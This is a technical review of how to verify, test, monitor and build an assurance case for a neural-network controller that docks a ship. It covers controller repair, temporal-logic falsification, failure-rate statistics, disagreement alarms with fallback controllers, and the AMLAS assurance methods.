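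ReachECO computes all the states the system could reach at each step. When some of them could become unsafe, it searches for a different command in the cells involved. If no command helps, it goes back one step and searches there, because a ship that is already too close and too fast can't avoid the quay by braking. A solver then combines the corrections so that each cell still has a single command. Kresse and colleagues proved that any repaired controller the method returns is safe for the stated number of steps if the model of the system's motion is valid. The method can stop without finding a repair.

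They tested it on three tasks:

- **Cruise control.** ReachECO repaired all five controllers in an average of 19 seconds, knowing only that a collision is unsafe, and proved them safe for unlimited time. It took 2 seconds when the researchers also supplied the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. In that version it changed 8% of the cells, whereas retraining the same type of controller on its failures changed 97%.
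- **Spacecraft docking.** All three controllers passed after repair. The one with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.
- **Driving a car in two dimensions.** The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to prove it safe. The violation may have been a rare failure that the simulations missed, or a false alarm caused by the verifier's approximations.

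This method doesn't work on the existing NTNU network, because the network's commands vary continuously with the state. A developer would have to train a new controller with one fixed command per box, and Kresse and colleagues describe scaling to systems with more state variables as the most important remaining problem. Such a controller is in effect a plain decision tree, but the figures for the spacecraft controller imply more than 330 million cells. A tree that size is suitable for proofs but too large to read, so a developer who also wants to explain its commands to an operator might still need a small surrogate.

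### Choosing between the options

For requirements on single commands, a developer should start with the network. Using α,β-CROWN to calculate a leaf's error bound means analysing the same network over the same box, so proving the requirement for the tree first is unlikely to save much work. The tree can still help the developer decide where to look for violations.

A tree with an error bound is worthwhile for the closed loop only if the tree is much easier to analyse than the network. It may not be, because the tree's jumps make it harder to follow sets of states. The tree seems most likely to be easier to analyse in a small region covered by a few leaves, such as the last 10 metres before the berth. The developer could first compute the largest jump between those leaves, then compute the error bound and check whether the ship can tolerate an error of that size. If it can't, more leaves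 might reduce the error but would also make the closed-loop analysis harder.

Letting the tree steer makes sense if it docks as safely as the network in simulation with realistic wind and current. The developer would then have to repeat the tests at sea with the tree in control. An exact tree is an option for a network with a few dozen neurons, or for a region where few neurons switch on or off.

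A developer who has not yet trained the network can make these proofs easier by using fewer neurons, limiting the network's slope during training, or having it imitate a predictive controller that already tolerates errors. The NTNU network has 800 neurons and no limit on its slope, which makes any of these proofs difficult. Training a smaller network for the same task might take less effort than proving that the existing one is safe.

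## Searching for failures in simulation and monitoring at sea

Available proofs cannot cover a whole docking approach in gusty wind, with noisy sensors and other traffic, so the developer has to test it. In service, a monitor has to catch the failures that the tests missed. A surrogate tree can help with both tasks.

### Writing a collision rule as a score

An automatic search for failures requires a precise rule and a measure of how close each run came to breaking it. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, provides both. It gives each run a score, called robustness, that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run breaks it. The score for "A and B" is the lower of the two scores, and the score for "A or B" is the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score in a time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.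 If a rule requires a ship always to stay more than 5 metres from a moored vessel, a run whose closest approach is 6.5 metres scores 1.5, and one whose closest approach is 4 metres scores −1.

In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, the rule for a vessel that has to give way in a crossing or head-on encounter amounts to this:

always (if an encounter has lasted 60 s, then eventually, within 75 s, the vessel has turned at least 20° to starboard, and eventually, within 150 s, it is off the collision course).

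The researchers convert every score to seconds so that metres and degrees are comparable. Suppose the vessel turns only 12 degrees in time. At its maximum turning rate of 0.86 degrees per second, it would need another 9.3 seconds to complete the turn, so it scores −9.3. A vessel that didn't turn at all would score −23.

A run with no encounter also satisfies an "if–then" rule, but it is no evidence that the vessel gives way properly. The researchers therefore score the encounter and the response separately.

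The regulations are much vaguer than the formula. At DNV, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025, *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*) wrote formulas for eight of the rules and had to choose numbers for terms such as "ample time" and "safe distance". Under Rule 17, the vessel with right of way must keep its course and speed, but act if the other vessel fails to give way. In their example, this vessel may manoeuvre once the ships are 7 minutes from their closest approach and must do so at 5 minutes, and the ships should never get within 2 minutes. Seven minutes is a distance of 6.5 km for ships meeting head-on at 14 and 16 knots, but only 430 metres if the faster ship approaches from directly astern, so the researchers added minimum distances.

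Experts can also disagree about the logic. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) gives the duty to keep course the lowest priority, so a vessel's duties can change when the other vessel turns. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may breach rule 13, under which an overtaking vessel keeps that status until it is past and clear. A good score shows compliance with the formula, so an authority should agree to the formula and its thresholds before testing starts.

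### Letting an optimiser look for violations

Falsification is an automated search for a run with a negative score. An optimiser chooses the conditions of a run, simulates it, and uses the score to choose the next conditions. This is usually more efficient than random testing, because the score of a near miss helps the optimiser find conditions closer to failure. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) applies this approach to ships, using a statistical model of the scores to guide the choice of test cases.

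For docking, the optimiser could vary the starting state, gusts, current and sensor errors. The developer has to keep these within the approved limits, because a strong enough wind would push any ship into the quay.

The 2025 falsification study used the method for training. Its optimiser controlled a second vessel for up to 20 minutes and searched for ways to make the network-steered vessel break the give-way rule. The second vessel also had to follow the regulations, so that any violation was the network's fault. In each training round, the researchers generated 16 such scenarios, using up to 320 evaluations for each, and added them to a pool of the latest 1,024.

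The researchers compared three optimisers against ordinary training on random scenarios, and trained each version ten times for 20 million steps. The tests used 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 hard ones from the pools.

| Result | Random scenarios, ordinary training | Random scenarios, falsification training | Hard scenarios, ordinary training | Hard scenarios, falsification training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
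| Runs with an encounter | 21% | 33–38% | 66% | 47–50% |
| Encounters handled correctly | 78% | 89–90% | 36% | 72–73% |
| All runs that broke the rule | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% | 42% | 13% |

The improvement in random scenarios is smaller than the second row suggests. The falsification-trained networks handled encounters better but also had more of them, so the share of all runs with a violation fell by less than one percentage point. The gain in hard scenarios is large, but each network had trained on some of the test scenarios, probably about one in 30.

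In random scenarios, the share of runs in which the networks reached the goal also fell, from 75% to about 45%. A ship that follows the rules but reaches its destination less than half the time is not ready for service, so a developer should report both rule compliance and how often the ship reaches its goal.

### Judging a controller from its runs alone

A regulator may have to judge a controller without seeing its weights or code. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for this. The regulator writes the rules in STL, records runs of the controller, and calculates four numbers for each rule: the share of runs that satisfy it, the average score, the worst score, and the average score of the runs that break it. The developer uses these results to change the reward and retrain the controller.

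The researchers tested this on a racing game and a small wheeled robot, using three rules for each and 100 recorded runs of each controller. After retraining, the share of runs that kept to the racetrack rule rose from 8% to 99%. The average gain across the six rules is 39.5 percentage points in the results tables but 43.8 in the abstract, apparently because one caption lists a gain of 53 points for a rule that went from 9% to 36%.

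After retraining, the controller left the track far less often, but its worst score for the racetrack rule was still −19. A docking network could improve in the same way and still hit the quay at full speed on rare occasions. Sakano and colleagues state that ROVER doesn't address coverage or rare events, so the regulator needs another way to decide which runs to record.

### Using the tree to direct the search

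The limits of each leaf in the tree can serve as the bounds of a search. Three kinds of leaf deserve extra tests:

- **Few samples.** The developer knows little about how the network behaves there.
- **High error.** The network may be doing something complicated that the leaf's formula can't reproduce.
- **Risky commands.** The formula allows strong thrust towards the quay at short range, for example.

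With 10,000 simulations and the 312-leaf docking tree, a developer could run 10 from each leaf and divide the remaining 6,880 among the 50 highest-priority leaves, giving each about 138 more. The network steers in every run, so any failure is the network's. The developer then has to check whether the ship can reach the failing state from an approved starting point.

The share of failures in such tests differs from the failure rate in service, which also depends on how often vessels reach the tested states. Suppose 40 of 138 runs from one leaf fail, but one docking in 5,000 passes through that leaf. If the tested states are typical of those passages, the leaf adds only about 0.006 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

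A leaf with many samples, a low error and mild commands can still be part of a failure, because a collision depends on a long sequence of commands. Some tests should therefore ignore the tree. The NTNU group didn't test whether a tree helps to find failures faster. A developer could test this by running a search with the tree and another without it, using the same number of simulations for each.

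### What failure-free runs can support

To estimate how often the ship will fail in service, the developer needs runs drawn at random from realistic conditions. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure rate of p or higher is ruled out at 95% confidence once this chance is at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

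Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 4,740 runs if one fails.

Even if the network had docked safely from all 150 starting points that Gjærum and colleagues tested, this would support only the conclusion that its failure rate is below about 2%. At that rate, a ferry that docks 20 times a day could fail about once every two and a half days. A network that fails once in 1,000 runs has only a 14% chance of failing at all in 150 runs. These calculations assume random starting points, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose theirs.

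Sea trials would take too long to verify stricter targets. Showing that this ferry fails less than once in ten years of service, or once in 73,000 dockings, would take about 219,000 failure-free runs, or 30 years of operation. Hake, Austel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, similarly consider it impractical to prove safety by travelling a set distance without incident, and propose testing by scenario instead.

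A simulator can produce 219,000 runs, but the result applies only to the simulated conditions, and the developer has to start the count again after every change to the network.

Fewer simulations may be enough if the developer estimates the failure rate in stages. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) does this for road vehicles. It uses STL scores to pick the partial runs closest to failure, then simulates copies of them further. Suppose 10% of runs come within 10 metres of an obstacle, 10% of those come within 5 metres, and 10% of those hit it. The estimated collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and each stage needs only enough runs to measure a 10% chance. The simulation must include random events such as gusts, or every copy of a partial run would end the same way.

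### Monitoring the rules during a voyage

A monitor can also calculate STL scores while the ship is moving. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues tested this in *Staying on Spec* (2026) with a one-metre model tug and a 2.6-metre model drillship in a wave tank. Their monitor looks up a precomputed set of states that the other vessel could reach in the next 2.5 seconds, then calculates the highest and lowest scores for an encounter. If the highest score is positive, the tug turns about 46 degrees to starboard, then continues parallel to its old course.

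They compared it with an STL monitor that predicts a single path and with the time to the closest point of approach, a common measure. The table shows the head-on encounters in waves.

| Monitor | Encounters | Detected | Ended in collision | Average time until evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of possible states | 8 | 100% | 0% | 5.5 s |
| Single predicted path | 8 | 75% | 38% | 8.6 s |
| Time to closest approach | 10 | 90% | 10% | 3.0 s |

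The last monitor reacted fastest on average, but it sometimes triggered too early or too late. The monitor that used sets detected all 40 encounters, which is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 7%, by the same formula as for failure-free runs. The researchers designed every trial to produce an encounter, so the results don't show how often the monitor would interrupt a safe voyage.

This kind of monitor needs no tree and works with any controller, but it can detect only the dangers written into its rules.

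### Disagreement as an alarm

A tree running alongside the network could provide the more general alarm that Gjærum and colleagues suggested but didn't test, since the two differed most clearly when the network failed. But some of those failures may have been unavoidable, for example because the ship started out moving too fast towards the harbour, and in such runs even a correct alarm would be useless.

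The developer first has to define what counts as a disagreement between the neural controller and the tree. The difference in total force and turning moment is a better measure than the difference in thruster commands. Jumps in the tree's output at leaf boundaries are likely to cause false alarms, because they create a disagreement even when the ship is in no danger. Requiring the difference to last several seconds would filter out brief jumps but delay the alarm.

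Before anyone relies on the alarm, the developer should measure four things on runs that played no part in setting its threshold.

A missed failure is a failed docking without an alarm. Estimating the share of failures an alarm misses requires many failures, and a good network rarely fails. If it fails once in 1,000 runs, 10,000 simulations yield about 10 failures, and an alarm that caught all 10 could still miss up to 26% of failures in the long run. Falsification can supply more failures, but they may not be typical of those in service.

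**False alarms** are alarms in dockings that would have succeeded. The developer should count them per docking. If the steps were independent, an alarm with a 0.01% chance of going off wrongly at each step would do so in about 8% of 800-step dockings.

**Warning time** is the time between the alarm and the last moment when an operator or automatic system can still prevent the collision. The hypothetical 500-tonne vessel needs 10 metres to stop from 1 m/s. If an operator takes 15 seconds to understand the situation and react, the alarm has to come at least 25 metres from the quay. For an automatic system that reacts in one second, the minimum is 11 metres.

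**Shared errors** occur when the tree and the network make the same mistake and therefore agree, as they may after a sensor fault. A tree fitted to runs in which the network fails may also copy those failures, and raising the tree's average fidelity could make this problem worse. The developer can look for shared errors by simulating sensor faults and by checking whether the alarm would have sounded in each failure that falsification found.

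### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the network fails in 1 of every 1,000 dockings and the alarm catches 90% of failures. In 10,000 dockings, the network fails 10 times and the alarm catches 9 of those failures. The other 9,990 dockings would have succeeded, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

| False alarm rate per docking | False alarms in 10,000 dockings | Share of alarms that are correct |
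|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.8% |
| 2% | 200 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |

At a rate of 2%, the crew of the ferry with 20 dockings a day would get a false alarm every two and a half days and a correct one about every eight weeks. They might well start to ignore the alarms.

Tests with many failures hide this problem. If half the test runs failed, 98% of the same alarm's warnings would be correct. The developer should therefore measure missed failures and false alarms separately, then calculate what share of alarms would be correct at the failure rate expected in service.

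### What happens after an alarm

One option is to hand control to a simpler controller with verified behaviour, such as one that only brakes and moves away from the quay. It must take over while the ship can still stop. Checking whether the ship can still stop, given its speed and distance from the quay, is a better trigger than disagreement between the neural controller and a tree, because it measures the danger directly. Disagreement could be an additional warning. The 2025 falsification study lists a provable fallback controller as future work and notes that such safeguards can be too cautious.

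Some systems correct the network's commands continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. Krasowski and Althoff allow their network to choose only from actions that a program has verified as rule-compliant. This works for a list of separate actions but would need extending for continuous thrust. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimiser to adjust a vessel's thrust and turning moment to satisfy a safety condition. In simulations with ten other ships, more than in training, 82% of runs succeeded. Such a filter can help, but it doesn't guarantee safety when position estimates are wrong.

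The ship could also stop and hold its position. The NTNU vessel's thrusters can push in any direction, which makes this easier, but holding still beside a quay in a strong crosswind may be harder than finishing the docking. The ship would need a holding area at a safe distance from obstacles and position measurements that don't depend on the sensor that caused the alarm.

A human operator can handle situations that nobody planned for, but only with enough warning and practice. The rules require operators to be able to intervene, and the developer should measure how long real operators take to do so. If they need more time than the alarm gives them, an automatic system has to slow or stop the ship first.

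Every takeover carries some risk, including those that follow a false alarm. In the example with a 2% false alarm rate, the network alone would fail 10 times in 10,000 dockings, and the alarm would give warning of 9 of those failures. Suppose the fallback prevents 8 of the 9 but causes a collision in 1% of the 200 unnecessary takeovers. The total is then 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 failures. If the fallback caused a collision in 5% of them, the total would be 12, and the ship would be safer without the alarm.

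## Writing the assurance case

By this stage, a developer may have test results, proofs about the tree, error measurements and alarm statistics. An assurance case explains how this evidence supports the conclusion that the ship is safe enough for a stated use. Under the MASS Code, it could serve as the applicant's summary of why the ship is as safe as a conventional one. Most of the evidence needed for an assurance case for the NTNU docking controller does not exist yet, and the tree can supply only part of it.

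### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as made of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the ship stops before it reaches the quay". Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The international standard for assurance cases, summarised in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), adds explicit assumptions. For example, if the argument only works when the measured position is accurate to half a metre, the developer must state this so that someone can check it.

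A defeater is a reason why part of the case might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, which for a docking ship could look like this:

- A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false: "The ship hit the quay in a simulated run within the approved wind limit."
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence: "The simulator had no wind."
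- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim: "The proof is correct, but it is about the tree, and the network steers."

Undercutting defeaters are the main danger for surrogates, because the evidence can be flawless and still not support the claim.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, calls for a systematic search for defeaters. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), this approach requires the team to refute every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt before the top claim counts as supported. A named person should probably sign for each accepted doubt, because otherwise the team could accept defeaters just to avoid the work of refuting them.

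### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of an assurance case that covers a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the method into six stages, each with an argument pattern, which is a reusable outline that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The method mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation for controllers that learn by trial and error.

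Neither version mentions surrogates in its list of stages, so the last column is a suggestion.

| Stage | Work under AMLAS | Change in AMLAS-RL | What a surrogate could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet, allowing for backups and human oversight | None | Nothing directly |
| Safety requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Requirements cover sequences of actions, so they overlap with those for the whole system | Leaf formulas that expose a missing or overly strict requirement |
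| Data management | Specify and collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the data sets | Leaves with few samples, which may need more training or testing |
| Model learning | Choose, train and internally test a model | Developers also record the reward function | A readable alternative to compare with the network |
| Verification | Test the model independently, verify it formally, or both | The verification plan targets situations in which the controller may fail | Proofs, counterexamples and places to search for failures |
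| Deployment | Integrate the component, test the system and monitor it | The log of erroneous behaviour covers sequences of states | Explanations for investigators and a disagreement alarm |

A surrogate fits most naturally into the verification stage. Developers who use formal verification must show that the formal model is "sufficiently representative of the behaviour of the learnt model". When the formal model is a tree, this means showing that a proof about the tree also applies to the network. Hawkins and colleagues include this claim in their pattern but explicitly leave it undeveloped, so AMLAS gives developers no instructions for supporting the hardest part of the argument.

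The method also requires that verification be independent of development and that developers not see the verification data. The same rule makes sense for the tree, so whoever fits it should not choose the states used to measure its fidelity.

### What independent testing found

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. The development team tested the trained controller in 1,000 random trials. A separate verification team then ran 500 random trials and another 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

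| Result | Requirement | Development tests | Random verification tests | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The controller appeared to meet all three requirements until the verification team started it near the obstacle; it then failed two of them. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the data management stage. For a docking ship, the equivalent would be a separate set of tests that start close to the quay.

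With 1,000 trials, the 60.2% success rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The 57.6% rate has a margin of about 6 points, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is below 60%. The unsafe-zone requirement limits every mission to 20 steps, but the results are averages, and an average of 15.5 is compatible with many missions exceeding the limit.

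The model-checking results come from another kind of surrogate, a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. The verification team ran 5,000 more trials to build it. It tracks only the vehicle's status, remaining energy and distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The results agree well with the random trials, but these overall figures don't show the weakness near the obstacle.

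The printed formula for reaching the goal also swaps the numbers for the goal and collision states, so it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that this is only a misprint. But proving the wrong formula would not show that the safety requirement is met, which is why AMLAS requires developers to justify each translation of a safety requirement into a formal property.

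### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides an argument pattern for explanations. Its top claim is that the model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". Developers support this claim by showing that they chose the right method, context and format. The method has to provide the type of explanation people need and match the model closely enough. Context covers when, where and to whom the explanation is available.

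A docking tree would need two such arguments, one for engineers and one for operators. Engineers reviewing the controller before approval need the leaf formulas to match the network throughout the operating envelope, while operators need a match only in the current situation. The operators' format lacks evidence because the NTNU group had not tested its displays on users.

Ward and Habli apply their pattern to a system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first network divides a scan into tissue types, and the second suggests a diagnosis from the resulting map. Neither network is interpretable, but clinicians can check the map because they use a similar step themselves. The NTNU network has no such intermediate step. A docking system that first planned a path and then followed it would have one, and an operator could judge the path without a surrogate tree.

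Research shows that even explanations with high fidelity can mislead. The "right method" claim therefore needs both low command error and evidence that the tree and the network respond similarly when one input changes.

A complete argument of this kind would show that the right people can understand the controller, but not that the controller is safe, because people can also understand a controller that steers a ship into a quay.

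### The controller as part of a ship

In research announced in March, DNV (2026) recommends assuring systems that contain AI by modelling the whole system, dividing risks into manageable modules, linking claims to evidence, and continuing assurance throughout the system's life. According to DNV, examining the AI component alone cannot reveal some risks, such as unintended interactions with people, equipment or surroundings. Surrogates have this limitation because they describe only the AI component. A docking tree can show how thrust depends on the measured distance to the berth, but not that fog has made the measurement wrong.

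DNV's *AssuranceOps*, an article on keeping assurance cases up to date, uses a ship in fog as an example. The claim that the ship can navigate safely depends on the claims that the vision model handles reduced visibility and that the autonomous navigation system remains robust in those conditions.

*A modular risk concept for complex systems*, by DNV researchers McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), proposes linking the parts of a system through assurance contracts, which express the constraints on each part. A docking controller's contract might guarantee that the ship stays at least 5 metres from moored vessels if its measured position is accurate to 0.5 metres and the wind is at most 10 m/s. The positioning system's contract would guarantee that accuracy. The owner could then replace the positioning system without repeating the controller's proof, provided the new one meets the same contract.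 If the proof also relies on the thrusters responding within two seconds and no contract guarantees this, the assurance case has a gap.

### A draft argument for the docking controller

Suppose the top claim is that, in the approved harbour and in wind up to 10 m/s, the ship makes dangerous contact in fewer than 1 in 73,000 dockings, the ten-year target from the ferry example. Dangerous contact could mean touching anything except the berth's fenders, or touching the fenders at more than 0.2 m/s. These limits are invented, and a real applicant would have to agree on limits with the flag state.

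The table assumes that the network steers the vessel and the developer verifies the tree instead of the network, because this use requires all seven supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Existing evidence | Missing evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirements:** the written requirements rule out dangerous contact | The simulator treats any contact as a failure and makes the ship's outline 10% larger as a margin | Limits on speed, wind and traffic, reviewed by experienced mariners | The controller can meet the requirements and still endanger others, because it ignores collision regulations and harbour speed limits |
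| **Training data:** training covered the approved conditions | About 6 million interactions in a simulated Trondheim harbour | Training with wind, waves, sensor errors and moving traffic | The approval covers weather the network never met in training |
| **Tree fidelity:** the tree's total force and turning moment stay close to the network's | Average command errors of 1.3% to 2.1% for the 312-leaf tree | Errors in force and moment, especially near the quay and in wind | The average hides large errors that occur together beside the quay |
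| **Verified properties:** the tree keeps the ship safe even if its commands are off by a stated amount | None for the docking trees | A closed-loop proof, at least for the last few metres | The real ship moves differently from the model in the proof |
| **Transfer to the network:** the network's commands never differ from the tree's by more than that amount | None | A proved error bound for every leaf in the region | Jumps between leaves make the error larger than the ship can tolerate |
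| **Testing:** the network itself docks safely | Simulated runs | About 219,000 failure-free simulated runs in realistic conditions, and sea trials | The simulator leaves out whatever causes failures at sea |
| **Monitoring:** the system detects danger in time to prevent contact | The tree and the network differed most clearly in runs where the network failed | Rates of missed failures and false alarms, warning times and a tested fallback | A sensor fault misleads the network and the monitor in the same way |

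An authority could not accept the top claim on this evidence. Even the basic testing record is incomplete. Gjærum and colleagues report that every run ended either at the berth or in contact with an obstacle, but they do not say how often the vessel made contact under the network's control.

The verified properties and the transfer claim are useful only together. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in each of the proof about the tree, the error bound and the model of the ship's motion. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all three are sound is about 73%. Once the developer has proved an error bound, the proof does not depend on the tree's measured fidelity. Fidelity is still worth measuring first, because a tree that performs badly in tests is unlikely to have a useful bound.

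Testing supports the top claim separately from the proof, because it examines the network directly. But if the proof uses the simulator's equations of motion, the two are not fully independent, since an error in those equations could invalidate both. Sea trials that compare the ship's real movements with those the equations predict would therefore strengthen both.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes prioritizing defeaters. For this controller, the lack of wind in training should come first, because fixing it means retraining the network, which would waste any earlier work on the tree, the proofs and the error bound.

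### How the argument changes with the tree's use

The requirements and the approved conditions stay the same for all four uses, but the role of the tree changes.

| Supporting claim | Explanation | Verification | Replacement | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree fidelity | Needed wherever people rely on explanations | A guide until there is a proved bound | Not needed | Needed in safe dockings, to limit false alarms |
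| Verified properties | Not needed | Needed | Apply directly to the controller | Not needed |
| Transfer to the network | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Testing | Of the network | Of the network | Of the tree | Of the network with its alarm and fallback |

An explanatory tree supports review and debugging. An engineer might notice a leaf that commands strong thrust towards the quay, confirm that the network does the same, and have the fault corrected before approval. The correction makes the ship safer, but finding no further faults in the tree doesn't show that the network has none. The tree alone therefore cannot justify the safety claim. Developers can check whether a case relies too heavily on the tree by removing it. If the top claim loses its main support, the developer was relying on explanations where tests or proofs were necessary.

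If the tree replaces the network, the developer no longer needs a transfer argument but has to justify the choice of model. Hawkins and colleagues note that decision trees may suit some problems with few inputs better than neural networks, because people can understand why a tree makes each decision. Docking has only eight inputs, but the developer would still have to show that the tree docks the vessel safely enough.

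When the tree is used as an alarm, only the monitoring claim depends on it. If the alarm proves unreliable, the developer can replace it with another monitor and leave the rest of the argument largely intact.

### Keeping the case up to date

DNV warns in *AssuranceOps* that teams often update assurance cases only sporadically, so the cases no longer describe the system in use. It recommends revisiting the case after every relevant event, such as a software change or a newly detected problem. For each change, the team has to determine which evidence it can reuse.

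Retraining has the widest effect. The old tree describes a network that no longer steers the ship, so its fidelity measurements, explanations, proofs, error bound and alarm thresholds all lapse. The old network's test results lapse too, even if the new network earns the same reward, because it may issue different commands. The developer can keep the requirements, the test plan and the simulator if the approved conditions have not changed. Building a new tree takes minutes, but people then have to review its hundreds of leaves.

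If the network changes only slightly, the old closed-loop proof may still apply. Suppose the old error bound for a thruster was 6 kN, and a verifier proves that the new network's command never differs from the old network's by more than 2 kN in the same region. The new network is then within 8 kN of the old tree, so the proof still applies if it tolerates an error of 10 kN. The old explanations do not carry over by the same argument, because two networks can give similar commands but depend on the inputs differently.

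Other changes affect different parts of the case. If the developer refits the tree to the same network, the network's tests remain valid, but the proofs about the old tree don't apply to the new one. A heavier cargo changes how the ship moves, so the developer has to repeat the closed-loop proof and the docking tests, even though neither model's command in a given state changes. A new berth or a higher wind limit may take the ship into states that no earlier test covered.

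Lee and colleagues point out that some AI applications depend on models that an outside supplier can change without notice. A network stored on board avoids this only if the supplier can't update it remotely. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash of the network's file, a short code that changes when the file changes. The developer can record the hash in every tree, proof and test report, and the ship's operating log can include it too. An assessor can then check in seconds whether the evidence applies to the network on board.

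### Questions for an independent assessor

- Who chose the test states, and had they already seen the training data or the tree?
- Did the developer fit the tree to the deployed version of the network, including its input scaling, any compression and the numerical precision of the onboard computer?
- Which claims would lose their support if the developer removed the tree?
- What is the largest known difference in total force between the tree and the network, and how close was the ship to the quay when it occurred?
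- Did the developer prove the error bound for the whole region, or estimate it from samples?
- Do the proof and the simulations use the same equations of motion, and how well do those equations match the sea trials?
- How hard did the independent team search for failures, and what did the developer change after each one it found?
- Which defeaters did the team accept as residual doubts, who approved each decision, and what new information would reopen it?
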